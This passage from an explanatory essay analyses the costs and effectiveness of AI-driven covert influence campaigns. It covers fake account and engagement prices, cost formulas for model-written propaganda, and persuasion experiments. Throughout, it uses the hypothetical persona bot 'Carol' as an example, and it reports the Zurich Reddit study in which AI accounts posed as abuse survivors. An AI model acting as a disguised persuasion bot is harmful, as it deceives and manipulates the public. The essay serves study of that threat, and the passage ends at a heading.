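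The increases are also too small to deter a campaign. At the average Telegram price, a 12% increase adds about $107 to the cost of a thousand verifications.

Payments to engagement sellers contain a similar hint. In an analysis for StratCom, Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced cryptocurrency payments and found that one seller, apparently based in Russia, received about $265,000 in 681 payments between September 2023 and October 2025. The seller was very busy in 2024, a year with many elections, and its business then fell sharply. The payments don't show what the customers ordered. The total is a minimum, because a seller can use many addresses and the investigators could identify only some.

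### Accounts with a past

An operator who doesn't want to open accounts can buy ready-made ones, at prices that vary widely. In 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found average prices of about one euro cent for an Instagram or X account and about 72 cents for a VKontakte account. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, counted 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024, with a median asking price of $157. The asking prices totalled more than $64 million, or about $1,700 per account, so a minority of very expensive accounts must have raised the average. The accounts may have sold for less than the asking price or not at all.

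A one-cent account can add a like before the platform removes it, while a $157 account often comes with followers and old posts, which make it look trustworthy and save the buyer the work of finding an audience. Age alone adds to the price. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) describes a shop that charged $9 for a new X account and $20 for an old one, since platforms watch new accounts more closely. DomainTools suspects that many established accounts are stolen, especially on Reddit, where a high score takes years of genuine participation.

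An old account would be worth the extra money for Carol, because a profile created last week that only discusses a bypass looks suspicious. But if its previous owner spent three years discussing motorcycles in another country, the operator has to delete those posts, explain them or risk someone noticing them.

Some sellers offer accounts that are ready to place advertisements. These cost much more than ordinary accounts, but they help get a message seen because the platform itself distributes it. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues spent €130 on advertisements from purchased accounts and received 206,234 views but only 200 likes, so the posts interested few of the people who saw them.

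### StratCom's purchases in 2025

Engagement sellers are easy to find. *DarkGram* (2024), a study of criminal channels on Telegram, found 68 channels advertising fake engagement that together promoted 4,051 websites. hack.lu's *Fake Likes, Real Risks* (2025) describes an analysis of 881 web shops aimed at the European Union.

StratCom has run its purchase tests since 2019. For the latest round, between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues published 126 non-political posts from 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, then ordered engagement for them from ten sellers. The sellers delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, and the researchers identified 30,011 accounts behind the activity. About 76.5% of the order arrived within 72 hours, compared with 96% in 2024. The researchers took the slower delivery as a sign that platforms were interfering.

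Five weeks after the purchase, they checked which accounts still existed. They also tracked how much of the engagement remained visible after four weeks.

| Platform | Accounts removed after five weeks | Engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
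| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts, compared with 13% in 2024 and about 20% in 2021. This average gives each of the seven platforms equal weight, however many of the accounts it had, so it isn't the share of all 30,011 accounts that were removed. Without VKontakte, the average would be about 43%. That is still a large improvement on 2024, but the average is a poor guide to any one platform, since TikTok removed only 4%.

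Platforms often deleted bots without removing their engagement. VKontakte removed nearly all of the bots, but most of their engagement remained, and Bluesky removed more than half without any loss of engagement. The accounts were checked a week later than the engagement, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the like count matters more to someone reading the post than whether the accounts behind it still exist.

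The StratCom report gives two figures for the share of bought engagement that remained on TikTok, 68.13% in a table and 83.13% in the text. The text says TikTok did worse than Facebook and VKontakte, which is true only of the higher figure. Elsewhere, the report lists TikTok among the platforms with the most noticeable improvements, which fits the lower figure better. Both figures are better than the 99.85% that remained in 2024, but the report doesn't make clear which is correct.

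The report also gives €252 as the cost of both the ordinary purchases and the separate advertising test. That is almost certainly the cost of the advertising test, in which the advertisements cost €130 and the fake comments under them cost €121. The ordinary purchases may have cost about $230, the total of the ten cryptocurrency payments the report describes, although these could include some of the comments for the advertising test. The comment totals for the two tests, 17,553 and 17,442, are so close that they may overlap as well. It is safe to conclude that everything cost a few hundred euros, but the €252 can't be used to calculate an exact price per like.

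NATO StratCom COE reported that its first experiment bought 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers for €300. Four-fifths of that engagement was still online after four weeks. Platforms now remove more fake engagement, but it is still cheap to buy.

### Likes, comments and conversations

Sellers charge far more for a comment than for a like. StratCom's 2022 figures, which COTSI reproduces, show that €10 could buy 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A like therefore cost a tenth of a cent and a comment five cents, or fifty times as much. Surfshark's *Fake engagement* (2026) also found that views were the cheapest product on every platform it studied, at $1.40 per thousand on TikTok and $6.70 on YouTube, and IT-Online, reporting on the same survey, lists comments as the most expensive. Individual purchases can be much cheaper. In StratCom's advertising test, comments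 cost less than a cent each, partly because sellers delivered more than three times as many Instagram comments as were ordered.

Comments may be priced higher than likes because they cost more to supply, since they need words and give readers and moderators something to examine. The higher price therefore doesn't prove that customers want comments more. A comment can also have more effect than a like. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a YouTube campaign that paid for more than 63,000 comments, at three comments per task. The same number of likes would hardly be noticeable on a very popular video, but few viewers comment, so bought comments can fill much of the visible discussion. In some of these campaigns, workers pasted text that the customer had supplied, so they could comment without reading or thinking about what anyone else had written.

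Any account can supply a like, but an argument with the worried resident takes several comments, all from Carol's account. StratCom's standard package contains likes, comments, views and followers, and Surfshark's survey covers the same products plus shares, but neither includes a price for an argument with a stranger. According to *An analysis of fake social media engagement services*, customers can often choose the quality, delivery speed, country and even the gender of the fake accounts. These options make a crowd of accounts look convincing but don't enable them to hold a conversation.

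The open market therefore provides good evidence that people pay for visible popularity. Min points out in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds* that major platforms have begun to pay users for engagement, which may create some of that demand. The market provides much weaker evidence about demand for political conversation, because an operator who runs conversational bots may buy only phone verifications or accounts, and these purchases look the same as a scammer's. In this trade, conversation most clearly makes money through fraud, where one convincing exchange with a parent can bring in thousands of euros, while changing someone's opinion about a bypass brings the operator no such immediate payment.

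Account removal also hurts a seller of likes less than it hurts Carol's operator. The seller can replace a one-cent account and may have delivered the order before the platform acts. When a platform deletes Carol, the operator loses her followers, her comments and whatever trust she had built with the neighbours. StratCom's removal rates come from accounts that delivered bulk engagement, so they don't show how long a quieter account like hers would last.

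Some operators may now care less about bulk engagement. In an analysis in StratCom's report, the detection company Cyabra compared fake accounts from 2018–2023 with newer ones. The older accounts mostly posted on their own pages and boosted one another. In more sophisticated recent campaigns, the accounts replied to posts by journalists, influencers and politicians with comments that fit the discussion. Cyabra sells tools for finding such accounts, so it stands to gain if they are sophisticated, but the strategy makes economic sense. A journalist's post already has readers, so a bot that replies there can be seen without the operator buying likes, and the operator would do better to spend that money on a few accounts that last.

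## What a campaign costs with and without language models

The construction firm behind Carol could instead pay people to write comments in favour of the bypass. To compare the two options, it needs the cost of one usable message, meaning a comment it is willing to publish. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) works out this cost for human writers, for a model whose drafts a person checks, and for a model running alone. The formulas below simplify Musser's, and the numbers in the worked example are illustrative.

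### One usable message

If a writer earns an hourly wage w and produces h messages an hour, each message costs:

cost by hand = w / h

At $10 an hour and 20 messages an hour, that is $0.50.

When a model writes the drafts, a person can read them and throw out the bad ones. Let c be the price of one draft, R the number of drafts the reviewer reads in an hour, and p the share fit to use:

cost with review = (c + w/R) / p

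Dividing by p adds the cost of the rejected drafts. Suppose a draft costs a tenth of a cent, the reviewer also earns $10 an hour and reads 100 drafts an hour, and half of them are usable. Each draft then costs $0.001 for the model and $0.10 for the reviewer. The firm needs two drafts for every message it publishes, so a usable message costs about $0.20. The reviewer's wages make up 99% of this, and a free model would save only a fifth of a cent per message.

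The saving therefore depends almost entirely on staff time. The reviewer checks 100 drafts an hour and approves 50, while the writer produces 20 messages. That pace leaves the reviewer 36 seconds per draft, including the time to read the thread it answers. If Carol's reviewer needs 90 seconds per draft to work out what the neighbours are arguing about, only 20 are approved each hour, the same number the writer produces, and the saving disappears.

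The firm can also let the model publish without a reviewer. It then saves the wages but may lose more accounts. If a replacement account costs a and publishes m usable messages before the platform removes it, the cost is:

cost unattended = c / p + a / m

The text now costs 0.2 cents per usable message. A Facebook verification costs 8 cents on average, so an account has to last for 40 usable messages to bring its cost per message down to that of the text. If it lasts for ten, the account costs four times as much as the text.

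Without human review, the unusable half of the drafts also goes online, and the worst of them can get an account reported. That hardly matters if the account cost one cent. An established X account bought for $20 that lasts for 100 messages adds $0.20 to the cost of each message, about as much as human review does. A firm using such accounts might save money by keeping the reviewer if careful comments make the accounts last longer.

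A second model could do the checking. Olejnik had a model make ten judgements of every reply in the persona experiment. If each judgement cost as much as a draft, checking each draft this way would bring the cost of a usable message down to about 2 cents in this example, a ninth of the cost with a human reviewer. However, p would then be the share of drafts that a model accepts, and real readers might reject some of those drafts. Musser thinks full automation suits campaigns meant only to distract people, because the quality of each post matters little in them.

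### The cost of building the system

Somebody also has to set up the software before it produces anything. If this costs F, the number of messages needed to recover the money is:

break-even = F / saving per message

Reviewed drafts save about $0.30 per message in the example. A system that costs $5,000 to build pays for itself after about 17,000 messages, and one that costs $100 after about 330. The table applies these figures to campaigns of three sizes.

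| Messages | Written by hand | Reviewed drafts, $100 build | Reviewed drafts, $5,000 build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $1,000 | $504 | $5,404 |
| 100,000 | $50,000 | $20,300 | $25,200 |
| 10 million | $5,000,000 | $2,020,100 | $2,025,000 |

A government that wants ten million messages can ignore the difference in price between the $5,000 system and the $100 one, because it adds only about a quarter of one per cent to the bill. But a firm that wants 2,000 comments about a bypass would pay more than five times the cost of a human writer with the $5,000 system, and about half the cost of a human writer with the $100 system. Chatbot builders and orchestrators therefore matter most to small operators. These tools often have a monthly fee, though, so a campaign that posts slowly for a year may pay it many times.

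Ease of use may matter to large operators for other reasons. Musser points out that Russian operations made little use of faked videos and images for years after the technology became available, and suspects that propagandists respond more to user-friendly tools than to better underlying technology. Some operators may also have little reason to save money, for example if a department's standing depends on how many people it employs.

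Lower building costs should also bring in new sellers. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the detection company Alethea, says in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* that generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence services. His claim is consistent with the arithmetic, but Alethea sells protection against such firms, and the article gives no prices.

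### Musser's estimates

Musser took wages and output from press reports about Russian operations. The Internet Research Agency's job advertisements in 2014 and 2015 offered the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour. In 2022, Cyber Front Z, an operation apparently linked to the agency, offered an undercover reporter $1.41 to $2.78 an hour. Cyber Front Z expected 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour, while the agency had asked its Twitter staff for five or six posts an hour. Across these ranges, a post written by hand costs between $0.06 and $1.91, with an average of $0.44.

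Because there were no figures for how fast people can check propaganda, Musser borrowed them from studies of programmers who accept or reject code suggested by a model, and assumed that reviewing is two to ten times as fast as writing. This assumption is the weakest input and the one that most affects the break-even point. A programmer judging a line of code and a propagandist judging whether a joke will offend its intended targets may work at very different speeds.

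Musser then ran the calculation 10,000 times with random values from these ranges. On average, reviewed drafts became cheaper than human writing once 25% of them were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, the cost of a post fell by more than 67%, which would save about $3 million over a campaign of ten million posts. The interval for that saving was $430,000 to $9.4 million.

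Few organisations publish on that scale. Musser estimated from the size of Twitter's published data files that only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had exceeded ten million posts in the covert campaigns Twitter disclosed between October 2018 and December 2021. The files have long gaps, so the actual post counts were probably higher. But many of the Saudi posts were automated quotations from the Quran, and using a language model to produce those would save hardly any wages.

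The estimates also leave out quality. A model can write a new message each time for almost nothing, while human propagandists often paste the same text, so Musser thinks the calculation understates what operators gain from using models.

Musser also asked whether companies that rent out models could make misuse too expensive. Each time a company catches an operator, regaining access takes a worker between half an hour and two hours, at an average cost of $6.84. If a rented model were the only one available and 75% of its drafts were usable, the company would have to catch about 4% of all drafts before hiring writers became cheaper.

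The result changes if the operator can download another model. If 70% of that model's drafts are usable, monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts, because the operator would switch to the downloaded model if it added more. This limit is very uncertain, with an interval from $44,000 to $3 million, but it must shrink as downloadable models catch up with rented ones. Developers' monitoring can't do much to make campaigns unaffordable, though it may still expose them.

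### Falling model prices

Developers charge by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. Musser used the 2023 price of GPT-4, $60 per million tokens, and assumed 40 tokens per post, so one post cost 0.24 cents. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna in September at $0.50 per million tokens written. Two months earlier, OpenAI had set the price of Luna's predecessor at $1.20, according to *Advancing the price performance frontier with GPT 5.6*. At Luna's price, the same post costs 0.002 cents, 1/120 of Musser's figure.

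The price of the most powerful models has fallen much less. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million tokens written, only slightly less than GPT-4 did in 2023. The fall in prices therefore mainly benefits operators who need no more than GPT-4's quality.

Musser's estimate covers only the text a model writes, but a conversational bot also has to read. The table below assumes that each draft takes 2,000 tokens of input (the persona, the thread and earlier comments) and 40 tokens of output. The token prices come from OpenAI's price list, and the wage, review speed and usable share come from the worked example.

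| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | One draft | Usable message with human review | Usable message unattended, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0002 | $0.200 | $0.0004 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.0044 | $0.209 | $0.009 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.022 | $0.244 | $0.044 |

About nine-tenths of the price of each draft is for processing the input text, so a long memory is expensive. However, OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has recently processed, such as an unchanged persona description.

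Astra costs a hundred times as much as Luna, but when a human reviews the messages, using Astra raises the cost of a usable message by only about a fifth. A better model could easily make up that difference by saving the reviewer time. Without a reviewer, the full hundredfold difference remains, so price matters much more to an operator who has automated everything.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a difficult science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year.

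These benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, and a model's chess score is a poor guide to how well it can write comments in the voice of a retired nurse. Roodman and Bye also find that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Models have been able to write short, fluent comments for several years, so the slower rate is probably closer to what an operator of simple bots would see.

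Prices can also rise. Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised the price of its V4-Pro model from $0.87 to $3.96 per million tokens at busy times, and to half that at other times. One reader commented under Roodman and Bye's article that some of today's low prices may be possible only because investors are covering AI companies' losses.

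Neither trend makes much difference to a campaign that keeps its reviewers. In the worked example, a 13-fold fall in the price of a draft lowers the cost of a usable message from 20.2 cents to 20.0 cents, and a tenfold rise increases it to 22 cents. Musser's results also change little. If the model cost nothing, the average break-even share would fall from about 25% to about 20%, and the $3 million saving would grow by roughly $160,000. Improvements in quality since 2023 matter more, because they raise the share of usable drafts and may lead operators to stop paying reviewers.

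### Whether writing was ever the main expense

Even before ChatGPT, some sceptics argued that propaganda was already so cheap to write that language models would hardly help, and that the expensive part was getting anyone to read it. Musser partly agrees, noting that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing its content.

Musser checks the wage estimates against the best published figures, which come from the Internet Research Agency. According to documents that BuzzFeed News reported on in 2014, the agency had 600 employees and a yearly budget of about $10 million. It had set aside half the budget for cash payments, which Musser takes to be salaries. That comes to about $8,300 per employee a year.

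If every employee wrote posts, writing took up half the budget, and a model that cut the cost of writing by 67% would have saved the agency a third of its money. Some employees must have worked on management, design or maintenance instead, and if writers received only half the wages, the saving would be about a sixth. Writing may well have been the agency's largest single expense, so the claim that writing was never the largest looks too strong. But at least half the money went to other expenses, which cheaper writing would not have reduced.

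This is one budget from one organisation, two years before its best-known campaign. Musser cites a broader estimate that governments paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020, but that total is less useful here because it doesn't separate writing from accounts, advertising or profit.

Account prices suggest that the sceptics' argument, that writing is a minor expense, has become stronger since then, partly because of language models. Twenty comments written by hand at $0.50 each cost $10, while verifying the account that posts them costs about a dollar even on WhatsApp. Human writing would therefore have cost more than the account, unless accounts disappeared very quickly or took a lot of staff time to maintain. An unattended model writes twenty comments for 4 cents, which is less than the price of verifying even a Facebook account.

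The advertisements in StratCom's test cost about 63 euro cents per thousand views. If a euro is treated as roughly a dollar, a comment written by hand for $0.50 needs about 800 readers to match that cost per view, a reviewed draft needs about 320, and an unattended comment that costs one cent, including its share of the account, needs only 16. Cheap text can therefore make it worthwhile to comment where few people will see it, such as at the bottom of a long thread or in a small local group.

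The comparison is rough because an advertisement and a neighbour's comment don't have the same effect. A stranger's opinion might interest people more than StratCom's advertisements did, or they might scroll past it just as quickly. The cost of changing one voter's mind depends on how persuasive the message is, which a price per view doesn't measure.

The number of readers also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of messages. If 3,000 people open the local newspaper's post about the bypass, Carol's first comment might reach most of them. A fiftieth comment from the same network might cost less than a cent to post, but it would bring the firm almost no new readers, because many people would have stopped scrolling before they got to it and most of those who saw it would already have seen several of the others.

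## How well a bot persuades the person it talks to

A message changes someone's mind only if that person sees it and then accepts it. The political scientist John Zaller separated these two steps in 1992, and they combine by multiplication:

people persuaded = people reached × share of them persuaded

If 3,000 people read Carol's comment about the bypass and it persuades one in a thousand, the firm gains three supporters. It would gain the same number from a comment ten times as persuasive that only 300 people read. But reach varies far more than persuasiveness. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while hardly any message is tens of times as persuasive as the average one.

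Most experiments measure only whether a bot persuades people once they are talking to it. Researchers pay participants and randomly assign them to a chatbot that argues for a position or to a neutral conversation, then compare their opinions afterwards. This isolates the effect of the argument, because the two groups are otherwise alike. On a real platform, researchers can rarely tell who read a comment, let alone what those people thought beforehand. But an experiment that pays everyone to talk can't show how many people would have talked unpaid. David Rand, who worked on two of the largest studies, points out in an article on AIhub that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them.

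### What makes a conversation persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. British adults, recruited through a website that pays study participants, discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The three studies had 76,977 participants in total, though some people may have been counted more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They had to stay for two exchanges but on average stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. Averaged across its versions, the chatbot moved them 9.4 points towards its position.

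Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by a model. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points, so a single text that people read attentively had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

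Other researchers have found no advantage for conversation. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which long conversations and tailored messages worked no better than one basic argument. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), chatbots and static texts worked equally well. Walter's two experiments had just over 800 people each, probably too few to detect a three-point difference reliably, so the larger study gives a better estimate of the advantage.

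Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a chatbot more persuasive. They checked its factual claims mostly by using another model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different training by OpenAI | +3.5 points | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 drafts (downloadable models) | +2.3 points | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
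| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | From 78% accurate to 62% for the newer GPT-4o |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's basic training | +1.6 points | More accurate, if later training is the same |
| Giving the model information about the participant | +0.4 points | Not separately estimated |

The second row is the most relevant to an operator who downloads a model. The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which of the bot's draft replies would shift a person's opinion most, and the bot sent that one. This raised the effect of a model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. But few operators could collect tens of thousands of conversations with before-and-after ratings.

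Personalisation made little difference to how persuasive a bot was. The number of checkable claims it made mattered much more, and each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, but 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims seem to be a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims without persuading more people.

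Telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave seven newer models the same instruction. It made the Claude and Grok models somewhat more persuasive, but GPT-5 raised support for its position by 11 points with the instruction and 20 without it.

### Candidates, expert opponents and petitions

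Opinions about a presidential candidate seem harder to move than opinions about policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a rating scale, which doesn't mean that 3.9% of them switched their vote. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that the chatbots' facts were less reliable when they argued for right-wing positions.

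In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared language models with people who are good at arguing, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The models still moved participants 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

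The models also wrote far more than the debaters. A typical model reply had 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers then limited a model to messages of about 50 words, sent at a human pace. It made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the debaters disappeared, though they had also practised against it by then. Participants found the limited model more human-like.

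A disguised bot has to accept this limit, because Carol would give herself away if she answered a neighbour with 300 words in one second. She would then lose the advantage that made the models more persuasive than champions. But a model that only equals well-prepared champions is still about twice as persuasive as the untrained online workers in the same study, and those workers are more like the people an operator would otherwise hire.

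Most of the effect had faded when the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again after five to ten months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The fading hardly matters if the bypass vote is next week, but a campaign that needs people to hold an opinion for a year would have to keep talking to them.

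Two studies tested whether bots can also get people to act. In the contest with experts, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, a model raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity raised it by 7 pence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions under their own names. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

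Telling the chatbots to use facts changed opinions more than any other instruction did, but it raised signing the least, by 16 points. Opinions moved mainly among people who disagreed at first, while signatures came mainly from people who already agreed. The construction firm might therefore gain more by getting residents who already like the bypass to sign something than by arguing with the parent worried about the school.

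The petitions and donations in the 2026 experiments were real, but the participants were taking paid surveys. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main difficulty in persuading people to act is getting them into a conversation at all.

### Chen and colleagues' cost per persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They began with two experiments on a total of 10,417 people. In the first, participants watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher explain why illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay, or discussed this policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

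The chatbot raised average support for immigrants' access to college aid by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher's video raised it by 0.349. Five weeks later, the effects had shrunk to 0.206 and 0.196. For the statement about college fees alone, both methods raised the share of supporters by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 after five weeks. The second experiment used a newer Claude model and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The chatbot again had no advantage, and the advertisements did slightly better on the full scale.

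Since the two methods worked about equally well on people who received them, the price of reaching people would decide which was cheaper. The researchers tried three ways of finding people to talk to a chatbot. They bought advertisements on Facebook's parent company Meta that invited people to chat, ran similar advertisements that offered $1 for a conversation, and calculated the cost of recruiting through a paid survey site. They then divided the cost of a conversation by the 5-point effect:

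cost per persuaded voter = cost per conversation / 0.05

| Method | Spending | Conversations | Cost per conversation, including the model | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisements | $199.74 | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisements with $1 payment | $264.35 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey site | – | – | $2.39 | $48 |

The language model costs only 5 cents per conversation. Almost all the money goes on finding people to talk to, so cheaper models would hardly change the result. A "persuaded voter" here means one more person who supports the policy five weeks later, which is much easier to achieve than a changed vote.

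For conventional advertising, the researchers assumed a price of $50 per thousand views of an unskippable video, or 5 cents per view. They assumed the video would have only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, because participants in the experiment had to watch it and were told to pay attention. That reduces the 5-point effect to 0.05 points, so the cost is $100 per persuaded voter ($0.05 / 0.0005).

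The chatbot looks cheaper than the advertisement only because Chen and colleagues did not reduce its effect in the same way. They asked twelve academics and campaign professionals how much of the advertisement's effect would survive outside the experiment. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. They used the 1% figure because field studies often find that campaigns have very small effects and because experts tend to overestimate persuasion. Both are good reasons to doubt the median, and both also apply to chatbots.

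With these figures, the cost of advertising per persuaded voter is $1 divided by the share of its effect that survives, or about $7 if 14% survives. Advertising becomes cheaper than all three chatbot methods once a little over 2% of its effect survives. If only 14% of the chatbot's effect survived too, the chatbot would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

The chatbot's effect may deserve a smaller reduction, because someone who clicks on an invitation and types an answer is paying attention, while someone waiting for a video may be looking elsewhere. But even with no reduction, the chatbot would not match advertising at $7. To do so, a conversation that costs $3.68 would have to raise support by about 52 points, ten times the effect in the experiment. The people who came through Meta were also less engaged, since only 73 of the 102 who started a paid conversation wrote a second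 message. Counting only those 73 raises the cost from $53 to about $73. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, partly because the Meta conversations differed from those in the survey.

Newer models narrow the gap but don't close it. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots raised support for the college-fee policy by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but the researchers adapted the second from their earlier study because a technical fault had replaced the advertisement with a blank page. They measured opinions only immediately afterwards. Even if the chatbot's long-term effect had doubled since 2025, a persuaded voter would cost at least $24.

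The Journal of Experimental Political Science has since published the 2025 study. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the published estimates as $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods. These are very close to the preprint's figures, so the published version probably rests on the same assumptions about how much of each effect survives.

Chen and colleagues don't conclude that chatbots are a greater threat than video advertising, because chatbots are hard to scale. About 8,250 people saw a Meta advertisement that offered payment, and fewer than 1% of them wrote two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would persuade 57,000 voters. Having the chatbot talk to everyone on the survey site would persuade 5,500. A month of video advertising could reach 42 million people, and the researchers estimated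 that it would persuade 21,000 of them if 1% of the effect survived, or 294,000 if 14% did.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The University of Zurich's experiment on r/ChangeMyView comes closest to testing a disguised bot in real use, because the people the bot addressed were unpaid and didn't know they were in an experiment. Users of this forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, describes how they produced the bot's comments.

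A model first excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers randomly assigned the remaining posts to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. For personalised replies, another model inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas. The software generated 16 candidate replies for each post, and a model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply, and it appeared under the post between ten minutes and three hours later.

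Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for human users. The difference between personalised and generic replies is far too small to show that personalisation helped, which fits Hackenburg and colleagues' results.

The comparison with humans is much weaker, because the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to bots and people. The human figure covers all direct replies by ordinary users, including hasty ones, while each bot reply was selected from 16 candidates. Personalised bot replies also did better than 98% of experienced users, but those users chose which posts to answer, while the bots answered only posts that had passed the filter.

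The researchers also excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts the bots commented on because those posts were later deleted, which left 478. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posts would make the bots look more persuasive than they were. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts earned 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or about 8%. This total covers a different set of comments, so it doesn't correct the 17% and 18%, but it shows how much the success rate depends on what is counted.

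The invented identities make the result harder to interpret. A comment on sexual violence may persuade because its argument is good or because the commenter claims to be a survivor. The difference doesn't matter to an operator, who can also invent identities, but it weakens the claim that the models argued better than people. A delta can also mean that someone conceded a single point, and people who post on this forum, unlike the residents discussing the bypass, have invited others to change their minds.

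The researchers had approval from a university ethics committee but did not ask the forum's users for consent, and they told its moderators about the experiment only in March 2025. Forum rules require people to disclose AI-generated comments. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators filed a complaint asking the university to block publication, discipline the researchers and apologise publicly, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*.

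Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but had given the lead researcher a warning. Reddit threatened to sue, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. In *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, Alpert and Adams (2025) consider the method flawed and the ethical breach the bigger problem. The software profiled people who had come to discuss their opinions, and some of them replied in good faith to a bot posing as a trauma counsellor or abuse survivor. The researchers checked for harmful content, but this did not address the harm of the deception itself.

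### From a paid chat to one reply

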